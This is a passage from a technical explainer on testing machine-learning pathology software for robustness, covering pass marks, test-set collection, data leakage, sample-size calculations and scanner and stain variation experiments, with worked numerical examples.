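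ISO published the final version of its machine-learning guidance in June 2026. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF praises the guidance's 15-row table of example hazards but finds that the guidance rarely explains how large a risk is or how to measure it. For example, it mentions sample size but does not develop the topic. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear for some products, including classifiers built on foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

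### Turning priorities into a specification

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose an intermediate document for turning a ranked list of risks into tests, which they call a robustness specification. It lists the situations that matter most for one task. For each situation, the developer identifies what degrades the input and which performance measure to protect, then writes a small number of quantitative tests for that pair. An entry such as "sensitivity for cancer when the stain is pale" includes both the measure and the degradation, while "robust to staining" would be too vague.

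The proposal responds to a survey that checked more than 50 biomedical foundation models for any evidence of robustness. Some models had several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

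These percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that 16 had no robustness test and only five were tested on data from external sites. Good results on several datasets were the most common evidence, but Xian and colleagues consider them a weak substitute for a proper test because developers seldom know how the datasets are related. For example, two datasets with different names may come from the same model of scanner. The survey included language models as well as imaging models, so its percentages are not specific to diagnostic imaging products.

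One of the paper's two sample specifications is for software that drafts reports from MRI scans. It covers data from the four largest scanner vendors and differences in acquisition mode, contrast, cropping and resolution. It also covers common imaging artefacts, the major organs and body sections, and requests unrelated to MRI. The software may refuse a scan if the image quality is too low. This is sensible, but a developer who allows it also needs to limit refusals, or the software could pass by rejecting every difficult scan.

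The sample specification contains no pass marks. It has the software "extensively tested" on four vendors' scanners but gives no number of scans or minimum result for any vendor, so a manufacturer that adopted it would still have to decide what counts as failure. Xian and colleagues want the research community to agree on specifications and regulators to use them in setting risk thresholds, which could eventually supply the missing numbers. The paper is a commentary and reports no experiment in which testing against a specification uncovered failures that ordinary testing had missed.

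### The dispute over adversarial tests

Researchers disagree about whether tests should focus on changes that clinics produce or search for the most damaging change of any kind. Xian and colleagues call the first approach priority-based and the second threat-based, though the second is usually known as adversarial testing.

In a threat-based test, the tester sets a maximum distance ε between the original image x and an altered image x′, and asks for the worst result the software can give within it. A common choice is the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the pixel values:

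‖x′ − x‖₂ = √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² < ε

With threat-based tests, nobody has to guess in advance which changes will cause trouble. For some models, mathematicians can prove that no alteration within the specified distance changes the result for a given image. Such a proof is much stronger than a finding that the software worked on 50 examples of pale stain. Threat-based tests also address deliberate tampering, which regulators take seriously but a list of laboratory accidents leaves out. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers inputs designed to make a model err, and the FDA's special controls for pathology software require a risk plan that deals with corrupted image data and altered metadata.

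The weakness is the distance, which does not measure how much two images differ medically. Suppose a tile has 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A slightly different stain that shifts every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of about 22. Suppose also that the tile's only cancerous gland occupies 40 by 40 pixels, and that changing each value there by 0.2 makes it look benign. That change moves the image only about 14. A limit wide enough to include the harmless stain change therefore also includes an image with no visible cancer, for which the software should change its answer. Testers can avoid this by choosing a much smaller limit, but then they leave pale stains, new scanners and folded tissue untested.

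Xian and colleagues favour priority-based tests over threat-based ones. They argue that threat-based tests cover many situations that would never arise in practice, that the altered images may not look real, and that mathematical guarantees do not necessarily carry over to a specialised clinical setting. They consider testing the changes that users commonly expect sufficient and more efficient. The results are also easier to act on. If sensitivity falls on pale slides, a laboratory can check its stain, but it can do little about a failure caused by a pattern of pixel changes that no scanner produces.

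Priority-based tests are not sufficient, because they miss any problem that nobody thought to put on the list. They can also miss failures that occur only when problems combine, such as when a pale slide is also slightly blurred. Because testers try only a few strengths of each change, the tests do not establish the worst case even for the changes on the list.

The two approaches overlap, as Xian and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer can use both. The order of testing should depend on who controls the images. The invented detector runs inside hospitals that scan their own slides, where tampering is less likely than a pale stain, so the five ranked risks come first. If the company later offered an online service that accepted files from anyone, threat-based tests should rank near the top.

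### Three kinds of pass mark

After ranking the risks, the company gives each one a test and a pass mark. It makes the altered images for the last three tests by restaining, rescanning or marking real slides.

| Risk | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner C lowers the scores | The same 300 cancer slides on scanners A, B and C | Lower 95% confidence limit of sensitivity at least 90% on every scanner |
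| Hormone treatment has changed the tissue | Cancer slides from treated men | Lower 95% limit of sensitivity at least 80% |
| The stain is pale | Two sections from each of 200 cancer biopsies, one with the normal stain and one pale | Upper 95% limit of the drop in sensitivity below 5 points |
| Part of the slide is blurred | 200 slides, each scanned in focus and with part of the tissue out of focus | Upper 95% limit of changed decisions below 5% |
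| Pen marks cause false alarms | 200 cancer-free slides, each scanned clean and with pen marks | Upper 95% limit of the drop in specificity below 10 points |

The first two pass marks are absolute floors. Applying them to the lower confidence limit means the company has to show good performance with reasonable certainty. Suppose the software detects 285 of the 300 cancers on scanner A, 282 on B and 276 on C. Sensitivity is 95%, 94% and 92%, all above 90%. The lower confidence limits are 91.9%, 90.7% and 88.4%, so scanner C fails because its limit is below 90%. The average sensitivity across the three scanners, 93.7%, would have hidden this failure. The company must fix the problem or remove scanner C from the intended use.

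A small sample also makes a floor of this kind harder to meet. In Paige Prostate's accuracy study, the lower limits of sensitivity were 88.8% on the home institution's slides and 90.5% on those from outside sites. Under the invented 90% floor, the software would have failed on the home institution's slides and passed on the outside ones, partly because there were fewer home slides (136, compared with 175). A perfect score on the precision study's 35 cancer slides gives a lower limit of 90.1%, just above the floor, but when the software missed one cancer on a repeat scan, the limit fell to 85.1%. A company therefore has to work out how many slides its floor requires before it collects them.

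Statistics cannot determine whether the floor should be 90% or some other number. Pathologists in Paige.AI's reader study averaged 89.5% sensitivity without the software, which makes 90% a plausible floor for a detector meant to help them. But a detector would clear that floor much more easily on slides with large tumours than on slides with tiny ones, so the pass mark has to specify the mix of cases as well as the percentage. The 80% floor for treated tissue is harder to defend, because pathologists are least likely to catch the detector's misses there. The company may have chosen it because treated cancers are scarce. If so, it should warn users that it has weaker evidence for these patients.

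Software can deteriorate and still meet an absolute minimum. If sensitivity were 99% with the normal stain and 94% with a pale one, both might meet a 90% minimum, although the software would miss five more cancers in every hundred with the pale stain. The third test therefore limits the drop from a reference condition. Suppose the software detects 190 of the 200 cancers with the normal stain and 188 with the pale one, because it misses four it had detected and detects two it had missed. The drop is one percentage point and its upper confidence limit is about four points, so the software passes. A limit on the drop is not enough on its own, because software that detects only half of all cancers under every condition shows no drop.

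Individual results can change between scanners even when sensitivity doesn't drop. The software could miss 15 cancers out of 300 on scanner A and a different 15 on scanner B. Sensitivity would be 95% on both, but the result for 30 patients would depend on which machine scanned their slide. The fourth test therefore counts changed decisions. Three changes among 200 slides would pass, with an upper confidence limit of 4.3%, and five would fail, with an upper confidence limit of 5.7%. A few decisions near the threshold will change even when the scanning conditions don't, so the company also needs to scan some slides twice under identical conditions. The limit on changed decisions, like the limit on the drop in sensitivity, needs to be paired with a minimum performance requirement.

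All these numbers belong in the statistical analysis plan. ISO advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start, as part of the concept for the device. Once the team knows that scanner C scored 88.4%, changing the floor to 88% will start to seem reasonable, and so will using the 93.7% average instead. A dated plan lets a reviewer see either change.

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommends that the label report the validation study's main outcomes and the performance criteria set in advance. This might not show the minimum performance required on each scanner, but it would be more than the public record offers for Paige Prostate. Innolitics lists the acceptance criteria for Paige Prostate's sensitivity and specificity as "Not specified".

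## Assembling the test set

Once a company has set its pass marks, it has to collect the slides. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer et al., 2022) gives a committee's final advice on how to do this. Developers should write the collection protocol first, then take every routine case over a set period from laboratories in several countries, leaving the artefacts in. Several experts should label the images. Developers should keep the test data undisclosed and test each finished system on it only once.

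The preprint by Homeyer and colleagues lists company addresses for nine of its 30 authors, from six companies including Olympus, Mindpeak and Tribun Health. The journal at first omitted the statement of competing interests. Its publisher correction, 13 days later, lists two other authors with ties to a seventh company, asgen, and no conflict for anyone else. Most of the rules don't look self-serving, because they make testing harder and more expensive for companies. The committee's remark that robustness requirements are "considerably lower" when a pathologist also assesses the slide needs more caution, because it is true only if the pathologist notices the software's mistakes.

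In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a College of American Pathologists concept paper, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) noted that laboratories still had no formal guidelines for checking machine learning software. Albert (2025) reported in *Working out AI validation and implementation* that the college planned to submit a fuller guide for publication in 2026. The Digital Pathology Association has published its own advice, *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, by Silberman, Parwani and colleagues.

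### Collecting routine cases

A consecutive series includes every eligible case that reaches the laboratory over a set period, such as a year. People who pick cases individually tend to choose clear cancers and clearly benign tissue and leave out slides that colleagues disagreed about. A consecutive series prevents this, but most of its slides contain no disease, and rare diagnoses hardly appear.

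Many studies avoid that expense. In *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025) found 22 studies that tested lung cancer software on outside data. At least 11 had a case-control design, in which researchers gather examples of each diagnosis separately. None was a completed prospective cohort study, which would enrol patients as they arrive. The reviewers judged 86% of the studies to be at high risk of bias in their design or choice of participants.

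Homeyer and colleagues want artefacts kept in for the same reason, as long as the images fall within the intended use. Keeping them lowers the score and makes more work for the experts, who have to label folded and blurred tissue. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, a guide for radiology, says that images must be free of artefacts that make them undiagnostic. The two positions are compatible, but the radiology wording makes it easier for a developer to discard a scan that a radiologist could barely read.

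Laboratories in different countries differ in their patients, diseases, equipment and working methods. Each additional laboratory requires another contract, privacy review and set of records to reconcile. The committee doesn't say how many laboratories are enough, but calls for experiments on how coverage of laboratories and scanners affects the quality of an evaluation. It found that test sets in recent studies typically had thousands of slides from hundreds of patients, but covered fewer than five sites and fewer than five scanner types.

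Even a large collection can lack information that a particular test needs. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) drew on 58,744 slides from 15 sites in 11 countries. The researchers wanted the slides for which pathologists had ordered an extra antibody stain, because such an order suggests that the routine stain left them unsure. Only three of the 15 patient groups had reliable records of these orders.

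The acquisition protocol therefore has to list the records each laboratory must supply. It also specifies how staff handle and scan the slides, when they may reject one, and what they do about missing data. The team has to settle all this before it sees any results, for the same reason that it sets its pass marks in advance. Planning mistakes are harder to correct once the protocol is fixed, so Homeyer and colleagues recommend checking for gaps and biases while collection is still under way. They prefer prospective collection, although it is slower, because hospitals usually assemble their archives for other purposes.

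### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development. The crudest form comes from splitting tiles at random. Suppose a slide yields 1,000 tiles and the developer puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. The test tiles show the same tumour, stain and scan as the training tiles, and some come from tissue a fraction of a millimetre away. A network can then score well by recognising the slide. Homeyer and colleagues say that a substantial number of published studies have this fault.

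Developers should keep all tiles from one slide on the same side of the split between training and test data, as in *Generalizing AI-driven Assessment of Immunohistochemistry across Immunostains and Cancer Types* (2024). They should split by patient first, because two slides from one patient could otherwise end up on opposite sides. For example, several samples from one prostate biopsy may contain the same tumour.

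Splitting by patient can still leave images from the same laboratory in both the training and test sets, so the committee, like the FDA, wants test images to come from different clinical sites than the training images. *PathAlign* (2024), which links slides to the text of pathology reports, shows one way to do this with The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour slides and genetic data. Its developers assigned 12,268 slides to training, tuning and testing according to the hospital that supplied the tissue. They aimed for a ratio of 2:1:1 but couldn't match it exactly because the hospitals contributed very different numbers of slides.

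A test set described as "external" may also share a scanner or laboratory with the training data. *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms* (2025) counts cases as external only if the patients, laboratories and scanners all differ from those in the training data. Cases from new patients count as internal if the laboratory or scanner is the same.

Leakage through public datasets is harder to trace. A developer may build a product on a foundation model that another company pretrained on TCGA, and then use TCGA slides as an external test set. Pretraining may not have used the diagnoses, but the model has still learned to represent those images, and may represent them better than slides from a new hospital. Eight of the 22 studies in Arun and colleagues' review used TCGA for external validation. This doesn't prove leakage in any of them, but anyone reusing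 TCGA now would have to check what data every component of the system was trained on.

In radiology, the benchmark guide cites a review of AI studies on lung nodules, 49% of which used the same public CT collection, LIDC-IDRI, or datasets derived from it. According to the guide, public datasets cannot validate commercial software, because vendors may have trained on them and mostly do not disclose their data. A vendor and a tester can look for shared images without showing them to each other by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. This only catches identical files, so it would miss a slide that someone has cropped or saved in another format.

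### Secret test sets and repeated use

Homeyer and colleagues recommend avoiding published datasets, ideally never publishing the test set, and having an independent body run the evaluation. They also allow each system only one attempt. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a true sensitivity of 95%, on the same 200 cancers. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 97.5% by luck. Real versions share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the developer will still tend to pick a version that scored above its true sensitivity.

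Under this rule, a failed test uses up the test set, and the company must collect new cases before it can try again. Other researchers cannot inspect the images or compare a rival product on them. *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* calls the shortage of open, representative benchmark datasets one of the biggest obstacles to assessing models accurately. *DALPHIN* (2026) provides an open set of 300 cases from six institutions, on which anyone can compare new pathology assistants with pathologists. However, once such images are public, they can end up in the training data of later assistants.

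The radiology guide allows more reuse. It suggests limiting the number of attempts, drawing a different random selection of cases each time, and not giving users direct access to the images. It cites a study by Roelofs and colleagues of machine-learning competitions on Kaggle, where entrants could check their scores repeatedly on one set of data before a final ranking on another. The study found few signs of serious overfitting. This is reasonable evidence that one accidental second run doesn't necessarily ruin a large test set. The evidence is weaker for a subgroup of 50 slides, where two or three lucky results change the score noticeably, and it doesn't apply to images that were already in a model's training data.

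Developers can use both open and restricted test sets. The radiology guide proposes a first comparison on an open dataset, then a test on a restricted dataset that was not used in development. Only the restricted test should count towards the pass mark.

### When experts disagree

Homeyer and colleagues want several people from different hospitals to label each image, because one pathologist's habits could otherwise become the standard. Silberman and colleagues recommend at least three pathologists for findings that a pathologist can check by eye, but accept one when a laboratory is validating a tool for its own use. If the software predicts something that nobody can see on the slide, its developers need a reference standard that matches the prediction, such as the patient outcomes that Artera used.

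Three readers allow a majority vote. If each were wrong on 10% of slides and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. But a slide that misleads one reader tends to mislead the others, so the gain is smaller. Three readings per slide also take three times as much expert time as one, plus any meetings to settle disagreements.

Radiologists can sometimes use stronger evidence than a vote. The radiology guide recommends using biopsy results or long follow-up where available, but confirming through follow-up that a lung nodule is harmless takes two years. Doctors mostly order a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious, so a test set restricted to patients who had one would leave out many ordinary harmless nodules.

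Errors in the reference standard limit the accuracy that a test can measure. Suppose a test set has 1,000 slides, of which 100 contain cancer. The expert panel misses five of the cancers and labels nine benign slides as cancer, so it is right on 98.6% of slides. A perfect detector would flag all 100 cancers and nothing else, but that includes only 95 of the 104 slides the panel labeled as cancer. The detector's measured sensitivity would be 91.3%, barely above a required minimum of 90%, and the lower confidence limit would be below that minimum.

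Errors shared by the training and test labels can instead inflate the detector's measured accuracy. If the same experts labelled both sets of slides, the detector may have learned to overlook the cancers they missed, and the test will count those misses as correct. Using different experts for the test set makes this less likely.

Differences in grading between pathologists at different hospitals can also look like poor robustness. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal its glands look, and some grade more severely than others. If software matches the experts' grades less often at a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner or the experts' grading. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for prostate software, one experienced pathologist regrades a representative sample of slides from every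 patient group. This makes the hospitals comparable, but the comparison then depends on one person's judgement, so the researchers also report results against the local pathologists' grades.

Dropping the disputed slides would overstate the software's sensitivity. Suppose the experts agree on 270 of 300 cancers, and the software detects 259 of those (95.9%) but only 18 of the 30 disputed ones. Its sensitivity over all 300 is 92.3%, more than three points lower. The committee advises documenting each remaining disagreement and the reason for it, which allows a developer to report both figures.

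### How many cases

Homeyer and colleagues recommend setting the sample size by the precision that the test needs, and point to presize, a free tool that does the calculation. For a proportion such as sensitivity, the simplest formula is:

n = z²p(1−p)/d²

Here n is the number of diseased cases, p is the expected sensitivity, and d is the half-width of the confidence interval. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If the company expects a sensitivity of 95% and wants to know it to within 3 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² = 202.8, or 203 cases. Only diseased cases count towards sensitivity, so if 10% of patients have the disease, the company needs about 2,030 consecutive cases.

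| What the company wants to measure | Diseased cases | Consecutive cases at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 95%, to within 3 points | 203 | 2,030 |
| The same on each of five scanners, with different patients for each | 1,015 | 10,150 |
| Sensitivity of 95%, to within 1.5 points | 811 | 8,110 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, to within 3 points | 385 | 3,850 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. The five-scanner figure assumes that each scanner is at a different hospital with its own patients. If the company can scan the same glass slides on all five machines, 203 cancers may be enough, though they would all come from a single group of patients. Silberman and colleagues prefer this kind of comparison to a full new validation for each scanner. In Allerton's *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (2026), Silberman says full revalidation would be resource-intensive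 and slow adoption without clear gains in safety.

A sample large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely can still be too small for a good detector to pass reliably. In the prostate example, the lower confidence limit for sensitivity had to be at least 90%. With 203 cancers, the detector can miss at most 11 and still pass. A detector with a true sensitivity of 95% misses 10 on average, and would fail by chance about one time in three. With 300 cancers, it would fail about one time in eight.

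The formula treats the uncertainty as a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the sample is small or the sensitivity is close to 100%. For an expected sensitivity of 99% and a half-width of 3 points, it gives 43 cases and an interval that extends to an impossible 102%. If the software then detects all 43 cancers, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, a better method, puts the lower limit at 91.8%. A common rule of thumb is to use the simple formula only if the test should produce at least ten hits and ten misses. A test with 203 cases and 95% sensitivity just meets that threshold. Some studies in Arun and colleagues' review were far smaller than this. The smallest used 20 samples, for which even a perfect score would give a Wilson lower limit of only 84%.

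The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. *The PAR dataset* (2025) contains 1,017 images of prostate biopsies from a consecutive series of 185 patients in Erbil, Iraq. The images show 339 slides, each scanned on three machines. If the software misses an unusual tumour on one of a patient's slides, it will probably miss it on another, so the second slide adds less information than a new patient would.

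Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of slides by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of slides per patient. The correlation ρ is 0 if results from one patient are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the company collects its 203 cancer slides from about 50 men, with four slides each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 2.5, so the slides provide about as much information as 81 independent cases, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 4.7. Using one slide per patient avoids the problem but discards the other slides. The analyst can also keep them all and calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing patients at random, with all their slides.

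Results from patients at the same laboratory are also correlated, because the laboratory stains their slides the same way. A thousand cases from two laboratories can give a narrow confidence interval for performance at those two but little evidence about performance at a third.

### Adding rare cases

Some important cases are too rare for a consecutive series to include enough of them. In the risk table for the invented prostate detector, an assumed 3% of cancer slides come from men who have had hormone treatment, so a series with 203 cancers would include about six from treated men. To measure an expected sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points, the company needs 196 treated cancers. At 10% prevalence, it would have to collect about 65,000 consecutive biopsies to find them.

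The practical solution is enrichment, which means adding cases of a chosen type from archives. The company still needs a selection rule, such as taking every cancer treated at each hospital over five years, or it may end up with the clearest examples. The extra cases also change the overall score. Suppose the software detects 192 of 200 ordinary cancers and 35 of 50 cancers of a rare type. Its combined sensitivity is 90.8%. If the rare type makes up only 1% of cancers in practice, the software's sensitivity there is about 95.7%.

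Enriching a test set can make it easier as well as harder. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes a test on 109 malignant and 41 benign prostate slides. Of the malignant slides, 38 were in the most aggressive of five grade groups and only four were in the least aggressive, where cancer can be harder to tell from benign tissue. Sensitivity may be higher on this mix than in a clinic that sees more low-grade disease.

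The largest distortion is in the predictive values. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged slides that contain cancer, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged slides that do not. For sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence π, the positive predictive value is:

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

The table applies this formula and its equivalent for negative results to a hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The first column uses the same mix as the 150-slide test set.

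| | 73% of slides have cancer | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 98% | 68% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 88% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

At 10% prevalence, about one flag in three would be false, and at 1%, about five in six. A pathologist who read only the first column would expect almost every flag to be correct.

The radiology guide therefore recommends natural prevalence in datasets for testing how software will perform in practice, and balanced numbers of normal and diseased cases for training. Homeyer and colleagues want the test set to include identified subsets that are relevant and large enough to give meaningful results. The prostate company can follow both recommendations by keeping about 2,030 consecutive biopsies as its main test set and reporting the 196 treated cancers separately. It would calculate predictive values only from the consecutive biopsies,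 and each hospital could recalculate them for its own prevalence.

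## Measuring scanner and stain effects on the same tissue

Suppose the hypothetical prostate cancer detector finds 95% of cancers at the hospital that supplied its training slides and 88% at a new hospital. The new hospital has a different scanner, stain and patients, and any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. A paired experiment changes the scanner or stain while keeping the tissue the same, or nearly the same. The tester scans one glass slide on several scanners, or cuts neighbouring sections from one block and stains each with a different protocol. If the detector's result changes, differences between patients are very unlikely to be the reason.

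### Setting up a paired experiment

Rescanning is a cleaner test than restaining because every image shows the same cells. Restaining normally takes a new section for each protocol, and neighbouring sections differ slightly. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took one tumour of each of 14 soft tissue types and cut it into sections 4 micrometres thick. They sent one section of each tumour to each of 30 British hospital laboratories, which stained it by their routine H&E protocol. Thirty such sections span 120 micrometres. A large tumour looks much the same across that depth, but a tiny cancer in a prostate biopsy could be missing from the last section. Testers can check for this by asking one laboratory to stain two neighbouring sections identically. Any difference between those two comes from the tissue or from the laboratory's ordinary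 variation, so only a larger difference between protocols can be attributed to the protocols themselves.

The choice of slides strongly affects the result. A cancer that scores 0.99 will stay positive on almost any scanner, so a set of obvious cases makes software look stable, while a set of only borderline cases makes it look worse than it would in a clinic. As in the main test set, difficult cases belong in a separately reported group. The number of tissue samples matters more than the number of images. Chai and colleagues scanned their restained sections on three scanners and obtained 1,243 images, but these show only 14 patients' tumours. Fourteen tumours are plenty for comparing laboratories but far too few for estimating how often a patient's diagnosis would change.

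Next the tester has to remove other differences between the scans. Stains fade and glass collects dust, so if every slide goes through scanner A in January and scanner B in June, the effect of ageing gets mixed up with the effect of the scanner. Cleaning the slides and varying the order of the scanners prevents this. In a restaining experiment, the tester should assign sections to laboratories at random, so that no laboratory always receives the deepest section. The tester must also keep the software version and the threshold fixed. If pathologists also read the images, they need a washout period of some weeks between readings so that they don't remember their earlier answers.

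A tester can compare scores for whole slides directly, but comparing tiles requires aligned images. Scanners place the tissue differently in the frame, and tiles with the same number of pixels can cover different amounts of tissue. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) used two scanners. A tile 224 pixels wide covers about 57 micrometres of tissue on one and 51 on the other. Alignment software shifts, rotates and stretches one image until it matches the other, and may also bend it locally to follow distortions in a neighbouring tissue section.

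*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PLISM, a dataset that combines rescanning and restaining. It contains neighbouring sections of tissue from 46 organs in 13 versions of the H&E stain, each scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of the same tissue. Software aligned all of them to one reference slide and cut each into 16,278 matching tiles. Testers should inspect a sample of the matched pairs, because adjacent tiles look nearly identical and a small misalignment is easy to overlook.

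Finally, the tester scores the results using two comparisons, and a test plan needs both. The tester compares each scanner's output with the reference standard to get a sensitivity or accuracy for each scanner, then compares the outputs with each other to check whether the same tissue got the same result. Earlier work mostly measured performance on unfamiliar scanners without making the second comparison. *SCORPION* (2025) addresses this gap with a dataset of 480 tissue samples scanned on five scanners.

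### Repeatability and reproducibility

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA calls this kind of experiment a precision study. Repeatability is how closely results agree under the same conditions, such as when one operator rescans a slide on one scanner. Reproducibility is how closely they agree under different conditions chosen in advance, such as other operators and scanners. The study measures only whether results agree, so it doesn't need a reference standard, which makes it fairly cheap. The agency suggests that reducing variation early may improve a product's chances in its main clinical study.

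The FDA accepts that such a study is not possible for some devices, for example because repeated use would expose patients to harmful radiation. This is an obstacle for CT but not for glass slides, which can be scanned many times. A CT developer can instead scan a phantom, an artificial object with a known structure, on several machines, or reconstruct one patient's scan data with several settings. Phantoms lack the variety of real disease, and reconstructing a single scan does not test a second machine.

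Repeat scans of the same slide differ even on one machine. Geubbelmans, Claes and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of whole slide imaging scan settings for computer vision*, scanned a lymph node slide three times at each of eight settings. Software outlined the nuclei in ten small regions and matched most of them across scans, but the measured size and colour of matched nuclei agreed much less well. In one scan the colour of the whole image had shifted. Agreement improved at lower resolution, but only because the images had lost information, which made the software miss small nuclei and outline the rest less accurately. The main experiment used a single slide, which is too few to estimate how common a colour shift is.

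A precision study usually analyses the software's continuous score, such as a probability of cancer, instead of its yes-or-no decision. The analyst divides the variation in the score among its sources. Suppose that, for the prostate detector, the variance between scanners is 0.0016, the variance between operators is 0.0004 and the variance between repeat scans is 0.0005. Only the last applies when the conditions stay the same:

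Repeatability SD = √0.0005 = 0.022

All three apply when the scanner and the operator change:

Reproducibility SD = √(0.0016 + 0.0004 + 0.0005) = √0.0025 = 0.05

The FDA also asks for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (SD) as a percentage of the mean. If the SD is 0.05 and the mean score is 0.60, the coefficient of variation is 8.3%.

Whether an SD of 0.05 matters depends on how close a slide's average score is to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and the scores follow a bell curve, a slide that averages 0.60 will fall below the threshold on about 2% of scans, and one that averages 0.52 will fall below it on about a third.

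Scanners account for 64% of the total variance, so the company should address differences between scanners first. Scanning each slide four times on the same machine and averaging the scores would reduce the SD only from 0.050 to 0.046, because all four scans share that machine's error.

Variance between scanners is hard to estimate from a few machines. If three scanners give a between-scanner SD of 0.04, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.25. With six scanners and the same SD, it runs from about 0.025 to 0.10. Adding slides won't narrow these intervals, because they already assume that each scanner's average is known exactly. A company whose intended use names only three models can avoid part of the problem by reporting each model separately, although two machines of the same model may also differ. The calculation also assumes that a scanner shifts every slide's score by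 the same amount. If one scanner raises the scores of pale slides and lowers those of dark ones, the analysis needs another variance component for the interaction between slide and scanner.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

The company's pass marks include a limit on changed decisions, which a simple table can count. Suppose the detector classifies the same 200 slides on two scanners and gets 180 right on each:

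| | Correct on scanner B | Wrong on scanner B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on scanner A | 168 | 12 | 180 |
| Wrong on scanner A | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Accuracy is the same on both scanners, at 90%, with 20 errors on each across the same 200 slides. But 12 slides are correct only on scanner A and another 12 only on scanner B, so the decision changes on 24 slides, or 12% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 17%). With 20 errors on each scanner, the number of changed decisions could be anything from 0, if the errors fall on the same slides, to 40, if they never do.

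Repeat scans on scanner A show how many decisions would change even without switching scanners. If six decisions (3%) change between repeat scans, most of the instability comes from the change of machine. If 20 change, the company should look at slides near the threshold before attributing the instability to scanner B.

AUC can also fail to reveal instability. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides imaged on different scanners. AUC stayed largely stable, but calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true, shifted with the scanner. Neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted robustness.

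### How much a change of scanner matters

Published experiments disagree about the size of the effect. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025), from the Seoul AI company Lunit, reports one of the larger effects. The researchers tested software that predicts from an H&E slide whether a lung cancer has an EGFR mutation, with laboratory tests on the tumours as the reference standard. They scanned 323 specimens on six scanners from five manufacturers and rescanned them at lower magnification on one of the six, producing 2,261 images. They kept 224 specimens for the final test and compared predictors built on five foundation models.

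For each specimen they divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the size of the mean score, then averaged the result over all M specimens:

CoV = (1/M) Σ σₘ / |μₘ|

The average coefficient of variation (CoV) ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across the five models, meaning that the typical spread between scanners was about a third to nearly half of the score. These figures are not comparable with the 8.3% in the prostate example because Carloni and colleagues used logits, the unbounded scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

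Two invented specimens show why the difference matters. If six scanners give one specimen logits spread evenly from 1 to 3, its CoV is about 0.35. The probabilities range from 73% to 95%, so every scanner gives the same answer at a threshold of 50%. If another specimen's logits range from −0.2 to 0.3, its probabilities range only from 45% to 57%, but its CoV is about 3.4 because the mean is so close to zero. The benchmark is good evidence that scanners change the scores, but the paper does not report changed decisions, so it is unclear how many patients would get a different answer.

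Skrede and colleagues found a much smaller effect in software that outlines tumours. They measured it with the Dice score, which is twice the area that the software and a pathologist both marked as tumour, divided by the sum of the areas each marked. It is 100% for identical outlines and 0% for outlines that do not overlap. The colorectal cancers in the scanner test came from a trial at 170 hospitals in seven countries. One laboratory in Oslo cut and stained all the slides, so the comparison isolates the effect of the scanners well.

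The mean Dice score ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across the five scanners, at least three of which had supplied no training images. This 1.7-point range is small compared with human disagreement. When two pathologists outlined the same breast cancers, their mean Dice score was 77%, and one of them scored 91% against his own outlines from two years earlier.

Mean Dice scores can hide changes in individual slides, just as accuracy can. Skrede and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two of the scanners slide by slide. The average difference was below 0.6 points for colorectal, endometrial and lung cancer and below 1.4 points for breast cancer. Neither scanner therefore had a large consistent advantage, but gains on some slides could still have cancelled losses on others. Comparing the software's two outlines of each slide would have directly measured how much they differed between scanners.

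### Staining the same tumours in 30 laboratories

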